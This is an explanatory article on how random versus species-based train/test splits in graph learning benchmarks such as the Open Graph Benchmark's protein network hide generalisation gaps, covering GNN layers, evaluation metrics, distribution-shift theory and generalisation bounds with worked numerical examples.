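# Species-based and other realistic train/test splits in graph learning benchmarks, and the generalisation gaps that random splits hide

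## Graph data, train/test splits and three ways to measure generalisation

Hu, Fey and colleagues (2020), in *Open Graph Benchmark*, trained one type of model twice on the same network of proteins, changing only the rule for which labels to hide from the model. Its score fell by 0.27 points from training to test proteins when the test proteins were chosen at random, but by 10.18 points when they came from other species. The Open Graph Benchmark (OGB) is a collection of large graph datasets, each with a fixed rule of this kind. To understand these numbers, the reader needs to know what a graph is, how a model learns from it, what a "point" measures, and which of several possible differences between scores is being reported.

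A graph consists of nodes, which represent things, and edges, which connect pairs of nodes. In OGB's protein network, each node is a protein and each edge represents a biological association between two proteins, such as a physical interaction. Features are the numbers available for every item, such as the word counts of a scientific paper. A label is what the model must predict, such as a paper's subject or a protein's functions.

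Graph learning benchmarks include three kinds of task. Node property prediction means predicting a property of a single node, such as a protein's function or a product's category. Link prediction means predicting whether an edge exists between two nodes, for instance whether two drugs interact. Graph property prediction means predicting a property of a whole graph, such as whether a molecule, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges, inhibits HIV replication. In node and link prediction, all the items usually belong to one connected graph, so a test item may be the direct neighbour of a training item, a problem that rarely arises in image classification.

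### What a graph neural network computes

A graph neural network (GNN) computes a representation, a list of numbers, for each node by repeatedly combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. Each round of combining is a layer. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, give a simple version:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\left(W^{(k)} \cdot \text{mean}\left(\{h_v^{(k-1)}\} \cup \{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)\right)$$

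Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the representation of node $v$ after layer $k$, $h_v^{(0)}$ holds the node's features, and $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$. Training adjusts the weights $W^{(k)}$. $\sigma$ is usually the function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose three nodes are connected in a row, A–B–C, with the single features 1, 2 and 6, and every weight is 1. After one layer, A holds the mean of 1 and 2, which is 1.5, B holds the mean of all three numbers, which is 3, and C holds the mean of 2 and 6, which is 4. After a second layer, A holds the mean of 1.5 and 3, which is 2.25. C now affects A even though no edge connects them. If C had started at 0, A would have ended at 1.25. A final step turns each node's representation into a prediction or, for whole-graph tasks, sums or averages the representations over the nodes before making a prediction. Because a trained GNN applies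 the same weights to every node, it can also make predictions for nodes that did not exist during training.

The GNNs that recur in the benchmarks differ mainly in how they combine a node's value with those of its neighbours. The graph convolutional network (GCN) from *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) takes a weighted sum of them. It divides each value by the square root of the product of the two nodes' numbers of connections, counting each node as connected to itself. For B in the example, that gives $1/\sqrt{6} + 2/3 + 6/\sqrt{6} \approx 3.52$. Hamilton and colleagues' GraphSAGE keeps a node's own value separate from the summary of its neighbours, so B enters the layer as the pair (2, 3.5), and each number gets its own weights. This helps when a node's own features carry most of the information, because they are not averaged with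 its neighbours' features.

The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) introduced, adds the neighbours up. In the notation of *Alleviating Limited Effectiveness and Multi-Class Collapse in Deep Graph-level Clustering* (2026), the update is

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{MLP}^{(k)}\left((1+\gamma^{(k)})\, h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\right)$$

With $\gamma = 0$, B's input is 2 + 1 + 6 = 9. Summing can distinguish neighbourhoods that have the same mean. For example, a node with neighbours 1 and 6 and a node with neighbours 1, 1, 6 and 6 both have a neighbour mean of 3.5, but their sums are 7 and 14. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* proves that, if one first applies a suitable function to each neighbour, a sum can distinguish any two different collections of neighbours up to a given size.

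The MLP in the formula is a multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network that applies layers of weights to its input. Used alone on a node's features, it ignores the edges, so B enters as 2 whatever the values of A and C. This makes it a useful control for how much the graph contributes. On Cora, a small citation network, Kipf and Welling measured 81.5% accuracy for the GCN and 55.1% for an MLP.

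### Splits, settings and metrics

A benchmark divides its labelled items into three sets. Researchers fit the model's weights on the training set and use the validation set for choices such as the number of layers or when to stop training. They report the score on the test set, which should play no part in either step. A random split assigns items to the sets by chance, while an attribute split assigns them by a property such as species, sales rank, date or the structural skeleton of a molecule.

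A graph split must also specify whether the test nodes are present during training. *GraphLand* (Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) distinguishes two settings. In the transductive setting, the whole graph is available during training and only the test labels are missing. In the inductive setting, the test nodes are missing too, along with their features and edges. If C is the test node in the small example, B has the first-layer value 3 throughout in the transductive setting. In the inductive setting, the training graph contains only A and B, so B has the value 1.5 until C is added at test time, when it changes to 3. The surroundings of the training nodes therefore also change in the inductive setting. The data loader on Open Graph Benchmark's *Node Property Prediction* page returns one complete graph and three lists of node numbers, which makes the transductive setting the default.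 The proteins of a "new" species in OGB's protein network are therefore in the graph during training, but without their labels.

Four metrics cover most of the results. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions. It works poorly when one label is much more common than the others. In OGB's larger molecular dataset, for example, only 1.4% of the labels are positive, so a model that always predicts negative would be 98.6% accurate.

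ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 50%. OGB uses ROC-AUC for proteins and averages it over 112 protein functions. Average precision depends more on the top of the ranking. At each positive item in the ranked list, it takes the share of items so far that are positive, then averages those shares. For example, 10 of 1,000 molecules might be active, and a model might rank 50 inactive ones first, then the 10 active ones, then all the rest. Its ROC-AUC is 94.9%, because 940 of the 990 inactive molecules rank below every active one, but its average precision is only 9.7%. A chemist who could afford to test only the top 50 molecules would find no active ones, and only average precision reflects this failure. Hu and colleagues chose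 average precision for the dataset with 1.4% positives.

Hits@K measures link prediction by ranking each true edge against a large sample of false ones and reporting how often the true edge places in the top K. OGB uses a K of 20 and about 100,000 false edges for its drug-interaction dataset, and a K of 100 and 3,000,000 false edges for its protein-link dataset.

A "point" is one percentage point on whichever metric the dataset uses. Gaps do not compare well across datasets, because losing ten points of ROC-AUC, where random guessing scores 50, is different from losing ten points of accuracy among 47 product categories.

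### Train-test gap, split difference and OOD drop

Write $S(f, D)$ for the score of model $f$ on the items $D$. Let $f_a$ be a model trained under an attribute split and $f_r$ a model of the same type trained under a random split, with the same data and set sizes. Three quantities then go by names like "generalisation gap" in the literature:

$$\text{train-test gap} = S(f_a, \text{train}_a) - S(f_a, \text{test}_a)$$

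$$\text{split difference} = S(f_r, \text{test}_r) - S(f_a, \text{test}_a)$$

$$\text{OOD drop} = S(f_a, \text{held-out}_a) - S(f_a, \text{test}_a)$$

OOD stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. The set $\text{held-out}_a$ contains items that were not used in training but come from the same groups as the training set, such as the same species. The train-test gap can also be computed for $f_r$, using the random split's training and test sets. Both OGB figures for proteins are train-test gaps.

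Some invented scores show how far the quantities can part:

| Split | Training items | Held-out items, training species | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 95 | 88 | 75 |
| Random | 91 | – | 86 |

Under the species split, the train-test gap is 20 points and the OOD drop is 13. The split difference is 11. The 7 points between the gap and the drop are ordinary overfitting, because the model does better on the items it was fitted to than on others of the same kind. The train-test gap combines this overfitting with the drop caused by new species. Heavier regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely) could halve the gap by lowering the training score to 85 while leaving the test score at 75, without improving predictions for new species.

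Another weakness of the split difference is that it compares two models on two different test sets. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, notes that a random split is easy to make and needs few labels from the new groups, but does not control for what is in the test set. *WILDS* still uses a random split for OGB's molecules, to stay consistent with earlier work, so one row of its main table gives a split difference while others give OOD drops. For Camelyon17, where the groups are hospitals, the OOD drop is from 93.2% accuracy on held-out data from the training hospitals to 70.3% on data from a new one.

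Even that drop may only mean that the new hospital's images are harder for any model. Researchers can test this by training a second model on a mixture that includes data from the new group, keeping the training set about the same size, and scoring both models on the new group. On the wheat-detection dataset GlobalWheat, the mixed model reached 63.3% and the original 49.6%, so difficulty cannot explain those 13.7 points. *Wild-Time* (2022) ran a similar check for shifts over time and found large differences on all its tasks. *WILDS* examined records of police stops in New York, where models did much worse for some racial groups and locations. Training specifically on those groups did not reduce the disparity, so it was not a failure to generalise. The paper suggests that noisier data may be the cause.

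Such controls require labels from the supposedly new groups, and graph benchmarks have seldom included them. *GOOD* (2022), a graph benchmark built around distribution shifts, at least provides a split without shift alongside the shifted ones for each attribute. Most published results for graphs are either train-test gaps or differences between splits, and readers have to check which of the two each paper reports.

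### Benchmark practice before 2020

Before OGB, most work on node prediction used three citation networks: Cora (2,708 papers), Citeseer (3,327) and Pubmed (19,717). The usual split was drawn at random, with 20 labelled papers per subject for training, 500 papers in total for validation and 1,000 for testing. For Cora, which has seven subjects, this gave 140 training labels. Researchers reused the same split for years. *A Comprehensive Survey on Graph Neural Networks* (2019) says most methods use the standard split, and warns that reusing one split underestimates the generalisation error.

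Kipf and Welling had already tested their model on ten new random splits of the same size, and accuracy fell from 81.5% to 80.1% on Cora and from 70.3% to 67.9% on Citeseer. Differences of that size matter when competing models are only a point or two apart. Even on a single split, a test set of 1,000 papers gives a standard error of about 1.3 points at 80% accuracy. *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018) compared four prominent GNNs over many splits and found that their ranking changed dramatically from split to split. It also found that simpler models could beat more elaborate ones when all were tuned fairly.

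The data had faults too. Hu and colleagues cite an audit that found information leaking between features and labels in 42% of Cora's nodes and 62% of Citeseer's. Despite all this criticism, the three networks are still by far the most popular datasets in the field, according to Bazhenov and colleagues.

Larger graphs existed by 2019, and scores on some of them were already close to the maximum. The clearest example is PPI, a set of 24 protein interaction graphs for different human tissues. GraphSAGE had an F1 score of about 61 out of 100 on it in 2017. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of true positives found). *Cluster-GCN* (2019) reports 97.3 for the model from *Graph Attention Networks* (2017) and 99.36 for its own. *GraphSAINT* (2019) then reached 99.5 on PPI and 97.0 on Reddit, a graph of forum posts. Cluster-GCN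 scored 90.4 on Amazon2M, a network of products that customers bought together.

Hu and colleagues attribute the saturation to the splits. They report that 83% of nodes are used for training in PPI, 65% in Reddit and 90% in Amazon2M, and argue that such large shares make training and test data artificially alike. But the 83% for PPI is the share of graphs (20 of 24), and the share of nodes is 79%. For Amazon2M, the split table in *Cluster-GCN* lists 1,709,997 training nodes out of 2,449,029, which is 70%, not 90%.

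A large training share does not by itself make a benchmark easy. *GraphSAINT* trained on 75% of the nodes in a graph of Yelp reviewers, and its best score was 65.3.

PPI and Reddit also have non-random splits. Hamilton and colleagues, who introduced both as benchmarks, trained on 20 whole tissue graphs and tested on two others for PPI. For Reddit, they trained on the first 20 days of September 2014 and tested on the rest of the month. Both are inductive attribute splits. They turned out to be easy, probably because the training and test data differ so little on the chosen attribute. Ten days is a short time for forum communities to change, and graphs of different tissues in one species may well share many of the same proteins. PPI is still used with the same split. *Toward a universal foundation model for graph-structured data* (2026) evaluates on it and on OGB's protein network, which is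 split by species.

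## Theory: why random assignment can hide a failure to generalise

PPI and Reddit were easy despite their attribute splits, so holding items out by an attribute does not by itself make a test hard. The difficulty depends on how much the test items differ from the training items. One line of algebra separates the performance lost to that difference from the performance lost to ordinary overfitting.

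Let $P$ be the probability distribution of the training items and $Q$ that of the test items. The risk $R_P(f)$ of a trained model $f$ is its expected loss on a new item from $P$, for example its error rate. The training risk $\hat{R}(f)$ is its average loss on the training items themselves. Adding and subtracting $R_P(f)$ gives

$$R_Q(f) - \hat{R}(f) = \underbrace{R_P(f) - \hat{R}(f)}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{R_Q(f) - R_P(f)}_{\text{shift}}$$

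The left side is the train-test gap, in losses instead of scores, and the shift term is the OOD drop.

A random split assigns items to the training and test sets by chance alone, so $Q$ equals $P$. The shift term is then zero for every model, however badly it would do on a new species. A larger test set would not reveal the failure, because it only makes the estimate of $R_P(f)$ more precise.

### A correct answer to a narrower question

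The score from a random split still correctly estimates how well the model does on further items from the same groups. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, proved this for cross-validation, which repeats a random split so that each part of the data serves as the test set once. The estimate is unbiased if held-out items have the same statistical relationship to the training items as future items will. The items need not be independent, and Rabinowicz and Rosset criticise the common belief that correlated data always rule out random cross-validation. Their proof covers squared error, and Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extended the condition to any loss function.

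Suppose a measurement on a protein equals its species average plus noise, where the species averages have a variance of 3 and the noise has a variance of 1. With many labelled proteins per species, a model learns each average, and a random split gives a mean squared error of about 1. For a protein from a new species, the best guess is the mean over all species, and the expected squared error is about 4. The first figure is correct for new proteins from species in the training data, and the second for proteins from new species. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) notes that predicting for new groups is much more common in practice than predicting for known ones, at least when the groups are small, such as households.

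In node prediction, $P$ is often the given graph. *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual theoretical set-up, in which $m$ of a graph's $n$ nodes have known labels and the risk is the average loss over all $n$. The decomposition still holds if $P$ is the pool of nodes the labels came from.

### Covariate, concept and label shift

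$P$ and $Q$ can differ in several ways. Let $x$ be the input and $y$ the label. For a node, *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) defines $x$ as the node and its neighbours within a fixed number of steps, including their features and edges.

| Shift | Definition | Protein example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $P(x) \neq Q(x)$, but $P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$ | Biologists have studied the test species less, so its proteins have fewer recorded edges, but a given neighbourhood still implies the same functions. |
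| Concept | $P(y \mid x) \neq Q(y \mid x)$ | A protein family repairs DNA in the training species and does another job in the test species, so the same neighbourhood implies a different function. |
| Label | $P(y) \neq Q(y)$ | The training species are animals and the test species is a plant, so photosynthesis proteins go from absent to common. |

What can be done about a drop in accuracy depends on whether it comes from covariate shift or concept shift. Under covariate shift, a model that had learned $P(y \mid x)$ exactly for every possible input would still make the best possible predictions. Real models lose accuracy because the training data had few examples similar to some of the new inputs, or because the new inputs are harder to classify. Under concept shift, even a perfect fit to the training species gives wrong predictions for other species, and more labels from the training species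 do not help.

The categories overlap, because a label shift can also change $P(y \mid x)$ and so produce a concept shift. Suppose a cue appears in 80% of proteins with a function and 20% of those without it. If half of all proteins have the function, a protein with the cue has the function with probability 80%. If only a tenth do, the probability falls to 31%, even though the cue is as common in each group as before.

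Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts*, also count a change in $P(x \mid y)$ as concept shift, and separate changes in features from changes in structure. Han, Rangwala and Ning (2024), in *DeCaf*, model each node as having a hidden "true nature" that generates its features, edges and label. They find that a change in this hidden variable, or in how features or edges arise, alters the probability of a label given features and edges. If they are right, pure covariate shift is rare in graphs, though their analysis assumes simple linear relations between the hidden variable and what researchers observe.

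### A species-specific cue and a universal cue

Suppose half of all proteins have a certain function and a model can use two cues to predict it. One is specific to each species, such as membership of a particular cluster in that species' network. Its meaning has to come from labelled proteins of the species, so it predicts the label with 95% accuracy in species seen in training and 50% in new ones. The other is universal, perhaps a stretch of sequence that does the same job everywhere, and is right 75% of the time in any species. With enough data to make overfitting negligible, the accuracies are:

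| Model uses | Training (%) | Test, random split (%) | Test, species split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species-specific cue | 95 | 95 | 50 |
| Universal cue | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Under the random split, both models have a train-test gap of zero, and the species-specific model scores 20 points higher than the other. A researcher would therefore choose it, but on new species it would score 25 points lower than the other model.

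Giving one model both cues does not solve the problem. If the cues err independently, the best rule for the training species is to follow the species-specific cue whenever the two disagree. The universal cue then affects only the model's confidence, which is 98% when the cues agree and 86% when they disagree. In a new species, the model is just as confident in each case, but it is right 75% of the time when the cues agree and 25% when they disagree, and its overall accuracy is 50%.

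The species-specific model is the better choice for some uses. If a share $s$ of future proteins comes from new species, its accuracy is $95 - 45s$, which stays above 75 until $s$ reaches 44%. The random split is a suitable test for a biologist filling in missing labels for well-studied species. Validation data matter as much as test data, because researchers use the validation set to choose models. If the validation proteins came from the training species and the test proteins from new ones, researchers would still choose the wrong model and only find out from the final score.

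Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-layer GCN that predicts a number from two features. One has a stable relation to the label, while the other depends on the label plus a disturbance with variance $\sigma^2$ that varies between environments, which could be species or periods. Minimising the average risk over environments gives the stable feature a weight of $(1+\sigma^2)/(2+\sigma^2)$ and the unstable one $1/(2+\sigma^2)$. The weights that work in every environment are 1 and 0. If $\sigma^2$ is 8, the unstable feature gets a weight of 0.1, and if it is 0.5, the weight is 0.4. The unstable feature therefore gets the most weight when the training environments are similar. The paper proposes penalising differences in risk between environments, but node prediction usually involves a single graph, so the method has to create artificial environments by adding and deleting edges.

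### What edges change

This problem is not specific to graphs, but edges make it worse because neighbouring nodes draw on overlapping sets of features and so become dependent. In the earlier three-node example, one layer reduces the distance between B and C from 4 to 1, so a model that has fitted B's label will tend to give C the same one.

That tendency helps when neighbours share labels, a property called homophily. *Transductive Generalization for GNNs via Optimal Transport* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists a homophily of 0.81 for Cora but only 0.05 for Roman-empire, another benchmark graph. If 0.81 is the share of edges that join papers on the same subject, which is the usual measure, then copying a neighbour's label would be right about four times in five without using the papers' content.

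Random splits make such copying possible for most nodes. If a share $q$ of nodes has labels, the probability that a test node with $d$ neighbours has at least one labelled neighbour is about $1-(1-q)^d$. For a node with four neighbours, this is 97% when 60% of nodes are labelled and 19% when 5% are. But a two-layer GNN also reaches the neighbours' neighbours, and with 20 nodes in reach, the probability at 5% labelling rises to 64%. If the split is by species and no edges connect different species, the probability is zero. Labelled neighbours are thus a species-specific cue like the one in the example.

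Labelled nodes can also cluster without a deliberate split, for instance when spam analysts choose which accounts to examine. *Shift-Robust GNNs* (Zhu, Ponomareva and colleagues, 2021) points out that combining neighbours' features can then increase the difference between labelled and unlabelled nodes, and reports lower GCN scores where the measured difference was greater.

### A bound based on distance from the training nodes

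Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, turned the idea of closeness into a theorem. They treat the graph and its features as fixed and only the labels as random. Let $V_0$ be the set of $N_0$ training nodes, $V_m$ any group of test nodes, and $g_i$ the features of node $i$ after combination with its neighbours' features. The distance from the group to the training set is that of its most remote member:

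$$\epsilon_m = \max_{j \in V_m} \min_{i \in V_0} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert$$

For large enough $N_0$, the risk on the group satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_m(f) \le \hat{R}_0^{\gamma}(f) + O\left(cK\epsilon_m + A\,\frac{\epsilon_m^{2/L}}{N_0^{\alpha}} + r(N_0)\right)$$

The training loss $\hat{R}_0^{\gamma}$ counts a node as an error unless the correct class scores higher than every other class by more than a margin $\gamma$. $K$ is the number of classes, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1/4. The constant $c$ measures how fast label probabilities can change as the combined features change. The factor $A$ grows with the width of the network and the squared size of its weights, and falls as the margin grows. The remainder $r(N_0)$ contains the terms that do not depend on the distance.

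The important term is $cK\epsilon_m$. Every test node has some training node within $\epsilon_m$, so the probability of each class can differ between the two by at most $c\epsilon_m$. The other terms shrink as the number of training nodes grows, but this one shrinks only if the extra labelled nodes are also closer to the test group.

The theorem needs four assumptions:

- One smooth function gives the label probabilities from the combined features for all nodes, training and test alike.
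- Each training node has its own, equally large set of nearby test nodes.
- The expected loss on the test group rarely exceeds that on the training nodes by much when $N_0$ is large.
- The weights and combined features stay bounded as $N_0$ grows.

It also requires a model that combines features first and applies an MLP afterwards, which strictly excludes the GCN.

The assumption of a single function, which rules out concept shift, is the one least likely to hold under a species split. In the two-cue example, a protein from a new species can have the same cues as a training protein, so $\epsilon_m$ is zero, yet accuracy falls by 45 points. *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) addresses part of this problem by deriving how label probabilities differ between nodes with the same features but different structural patterns, and it proves another bound for subgroups.

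Even where the assumptions hold, the bound does not predict the size of the gap, because the $O$ notation leaves out a constant. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory compares only upper limits on the error, so they tested the ordering in experiments. They drew random splits of Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, sorted the 1,000 test nodes by distance from the training set, and divided them into five equal groups. Across 40 trials, accuracy fell from the nearest group to the farthest for all four GNNs on all three networks, except for one model on Cora. Grouping nodes by the number of steps to the nearest training node gave a similar trend. Grouping them by number of connections did not, so the decline seems to come from distance from the training set and not from a node's position in the graph as such. The average score of a random split therefore includes some nodes on which the model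 does noticeably worse, but too few to show how it would do if all test nodes were remote.

### A bound based on telling the groups apart

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, had a more general result, for any binary classifier trained on one distribution and used on another. Let $H$ be the class of models under consideration. The divergence between $P$ and $Q$ measures how much the rate of disagreement between two models in $H$ can change from one distribution to the other:

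$$d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q) = 2\sup_{h,h' \in H} \left| \Pr_P[h \neq h'] - \Pr_Q[h \neq h'] \right|$$

Let $\lambda$ be the lowest sum of risks on $P$ and $Q$ that any single model in $H$ achieves. With $n$ unlabelled items from each distribution, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{d}_{H\Delta H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2n)+\log(2/\delta)}{n}} + \lambda$$

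where $\hat{d}$ is the divergence estimated from the samples and $v$ is the VC dimension of $H$, the largest number of items that its models can label in every possible way.

The two-cue example here assumes unlimited unlabelled data and a class containing only the two models. The best joint model uses the universal cue and has a risk of 0.25 in each group, so $\lambda$ is 0.5. The models disagree on 27.5% of proteins in the training species and 50% in new ones, so half the divergence is 0.225. For the species-specific model, the limit on risk in new species is 0.05 + 0.225 + 0.5 = 0.775, and the true risk is 0.5. For the universal model, the limit is 0.25 + 0.225 + 0.5 = 0.975, and the true risk is 0.25.

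Both limits are valid, but they rank the models in the wrong order. The divergence and $\lambda$ are the same for every model in the class, so the bound always ranks models by their risk on $P$, as a random split does.

The theorem allows the labelling rule to differ between the two groups, which makes it more general than that of Ma and colleagues. The term $\lambda$ accounts for any conflict between the rules. But computing $\lambda$ requires labels from the new group, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of those labels would not need to adapt a model from elsewhere. The theorem also requires items within each distribution to be independent, which connected nodes are not.

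The bound is very loose as a numerical forecast. The paper's experiments used linear models with a VC dimension of 1,601 to classify product reviews as positive or negative, with between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000 reviews and $\delta$ at 0.05, the square-root term alone is about 9.7, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take almost 100 million reviews. The divergence also reaches its maximum if some model in the class can tell perfectly which species a protein comes from. Half the divergence is then 1, which makes the bound useless, even if the distinguishing feature has nothing to do with the protein's function.

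Ben-David and colleagues say they had too little data to get meaningful numbers from the theory. They had more success using it for comparisons. They trained a classifier to tell two product types apart, and the better it did, the more accuracy a sentiment model tended to lose when it was trained on one type and tested on the other.

### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Much of the newer work still concerns the overfitting term. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) finds less theory for test data unlike the training data than for test data like it. Park and colleagues, for example, made progress on overfitting with a bound based on the distance between training and test nodes of the same class in the model's own representation, plus a term for differences in class proportions. For each of 45 combinations of nine datasets and five GNN types, they compared the bound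 with measured gaps across 18 model configurations. The rank correlation was positive in 44 combinations, while an older PAC-Bayesian bound had a negative correlation in 33. Rank correlation measures how well a bound orders the configurations by gap, not how well it predicts the size of the gap. The main theorem averages both distance and class proportions over random splits, so it does not apply to a held-out species, but a variant in the paper's appendix holds for any given split.

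Other papers allow for changes in the data. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Graph Convolutional Networks on Inductive Node Classification* (2025) treats features, labels and edges as random and covers nodes that join the graph after training. Its bounds have separate terms for dependence between nodes and for change in their distribution, but the specific results are for one-layer GCNs. *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes earlier bounds in which the generalisation gap shrinks with the number of training nodes and grows with the mismatch between the process that generated the graph and the one the theory assumes. It argues that most existing bounds do not analyse how the graph's structure affects generalisation, and proposes one that does.

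*A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS* (Wan, Mu and Kaski, 2026) gives the result closest to a species split. It concerns whole graphs, such as molecules, and assumes that each class has its own random process, which places nodes in a hidden space and connects them according to their positions. In the resulting bound, the penalty for moving to a new group is the product of three factors: the distance between the groups' hidden distributions, the complexity of the model class, and the size of the model's possible errors. The paper presents the bound as a source of qualitative predictions, not as a tight estimate of error.

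They tested the distance factor on chemicals labelled for whether they cause cancer in male mice, female mice, male rats or female rats. Training a GIN on each group and testing it on the other three gave 12 transfers, across which the estimated distance had a correlation of 0.726 with the test loss. This is encouraging, but the 12 transfers involve only four groups, so they are far from independent. The distance also compares graphs class by class, which requires labels from the new group. And the theorem assumes that the labelling rule stays the same across groups, whereas a chemical may cause cancer in rats but not in mice.

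## Holding out whole species: protein networks

The chemicals tested on rats and mice gave only four groups to transfer between. OGB has two much larger datasets that hold out whole species. In ogbn-proteins, a model predicts the functions of individual proteins in one big network. In ogbg-ppa, it receives a small piece of a protein network and predicts which branch of the tree of life the piece comes from. (A third protein dataset, ogbl-ppa, splits its edges by measurement method and not by species.)

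### The ogbn-proteins network

The network contains 132,534 proteins from eight species and 39,561,252 edges, so the average protein has 597 connections. Each edge has eight confidence scores between 0 and 1, one for each type of association between the two proteins, such as physical interaction, co-expression (the two genes are active together) and homology (the two proteins descend from a common ancestor). The edges come from STRING, a public database of protein associations, and the 112 function labels come from the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what proteins do.

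The proteins have no features, so Hu and colleagues gave each one the average score of its edges for each type of evidence. A protein with two edges, scored 0.9 and 0.1 for physical interaction and 0 and 0.6 for homology, would get 0.5 for physical interaction and 0.3 for homology. A model therefore starts with eight numbers per protein, which describe how well connected the protein is and on what kind of evidence. The input does not include the protein's amino-acid sequence.

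The split puts about 86,000 proteins (65%) in the training set, 21,000 (16%) in validation and 25,000 (19%) in test, and keeps all the proteins of a species in the same set. Neither the paper nor the dataset page of the Open Graph Benchmark names the species in each set. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes and other vertebrates have similar numbers, so the validation and test sets could each contain a single vertebrate species, or several species with fewer genes.

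### Ten points lost on new species

Hu and colleagues published these baselines in 2020. The scores are ROC-AUC in percent, averaged over ten training runs. Node2vec is an older method that represents each node based on which other nodes appear near it on random walks through the graph.

| Model and split | Training | Validation | Test | Train-test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, species | 81.78 | 77.06 | 72.04 | 9.74 |
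| Node2vec, species | 79.76 | 70.07 | 68.81 | 10.95 |
| GCN, species | 82.77 | 79.21 | 72.51 | 10.26 |
| GraphSAGE, species | 87.86 | 83.34 | 77.68 | 10.18 |
| GraphSAGE, random | 88.10 | – | 87.83 | 0.27 |

GraphSAGE's training scores under the two splits differ by only 0.24 points. The model fits the training species about as well as it fits a random mixture of all eight, so almost all of the loss occurs on the test proteins. This is also why the train-test gap of 10.18 points is close to the split difference of 10.15. Ordinary overfitting is about 0.3 points under the random split. If it is similar under the species split, the earlier decomposition attributes nearly 10 points of the gap to the change of species.

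The four models have similar gaps between training and test scores, even though their test scores range over nearly nine points. GraphSAGE beats the GCN by 5.09 points on the training species and 5.17 on the test species, so the better architecture left the gap almost unchanged.

In Hu and colleagues' results table, the GCN beats the MLP on all three sets, although they write that the MLP did better. The GCN's lead on the test set is only half a point, about the size of the variation between runs, so combining neighbours' features as the GCN does gained very little. This is probably because the network is so dense. When a protein has 597 neighbours with similar numbers of connections, the GCN gives the protein's own features a weight of only about 1 in 598. GraphSAGE keeps those features separate from the neighbours' features, and Hu and colleagues also attribute its advantage to information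 about the central protein. The MLP is a weaker control here than on a citation network because its inputs are already averages over edges.

They also tried telling the model which species each protein belongs to, using eight inputs, one set to 1 and the rest to 0. This did not work well, which they attribute to the split. The input for the test species is always 0 during training, so the model cannot learn what it means. The inputs for the training species can only help the model fit those species, for instance by letting it learn how common each function is in each one. Under a random split, the same feature might well have raised the score.

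### Other reasons why the test species could score lower

The test species may be harder to predict for any model. The random split gives a rough check, as the mixed training sets in *WILDS* do, because its training data include labels from the species that are otherwise held out. About 35% of its test proteins come from those species. If the other 65% score about 87.6 (the score on the training species minus the overfitting), the 35% must average about 88 for the total to reach 87.83. On this estimate, the held-out species are not unusually hard once the model has labels from them. However, the calculation wrongly treats the ROC-AUC for mixed species as an average of separate ROC-AUCs.

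When a set contains several species, ROC-AUC also compares positives from one species with negatives from another. Suppose half of the proteins come from species A, where 40% have a certain function, and half from species B, where 10% have it. A model that recognises only the species, and ranks every protein of A above every protein of B, has a ROC-AUC of 70% overall but 50% within each species, which is no better than guessing. The averaged edge scores may well reveal the species, since they depend on how thoroughly biologists have studied it. If the test set contains only one species, recognising the species can't raise the test score, but it can still raise the training score and both scores of the random split. Part of the ten-point gap could therefore come from the make-up of the test set rather than from a reduced ability to distinguish proteins. Separate scores for each species would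 show whether it does, but the paper reports only pooled scores.

Uneven annotation can also distort scores, because a missing function label may mean that a protein lacks the function or that nobody has looked for it. Suppose 10% of a species' proteins have a function, biologists have recorded it for a random half of them, and a model has a true ROC-AUC of 90%. The unrecorded half now count as negatives, although the model ranks them as highly as the recorded ones, and the measured ROC-AUC falls to 87.9%. A model can therefore score about two points lower on a neglected species than on a well-studied one, even if it predicts equally well on both. Other labels can inflate scores. Curators infer some Gene Ontology labels from similar proteins in other species, and a model that learns to make the same inference will appear to have learned biology that carries across species. Hu and colleagues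 do not state whether they excluded such labels.

### What training and test species still share

The setting is transductive, so the model has the test species' proteins and edges during training. This matches the task of a biologist who already has an association network for a species and wants to fill in protein functions. It is a weaker guide to performance on a newly sequenced organism, for which most of those 597 connections per protein would not exist yet.

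Edges also cross between species, as the graph statistics in Hu and colleagues' paper imply. The paper reports the share of nodes in the largest connected component as 1.000, which after rounding leaves at most 66 proteins outside it. If no edge joined two species, no component could be larger than the largest species. According to the table's heading, the statistics were calculated on training graphs, but the average of 597 connections per protein is exactly what the full edge and node counts give, so for this dataset the statistics cover the whole network.

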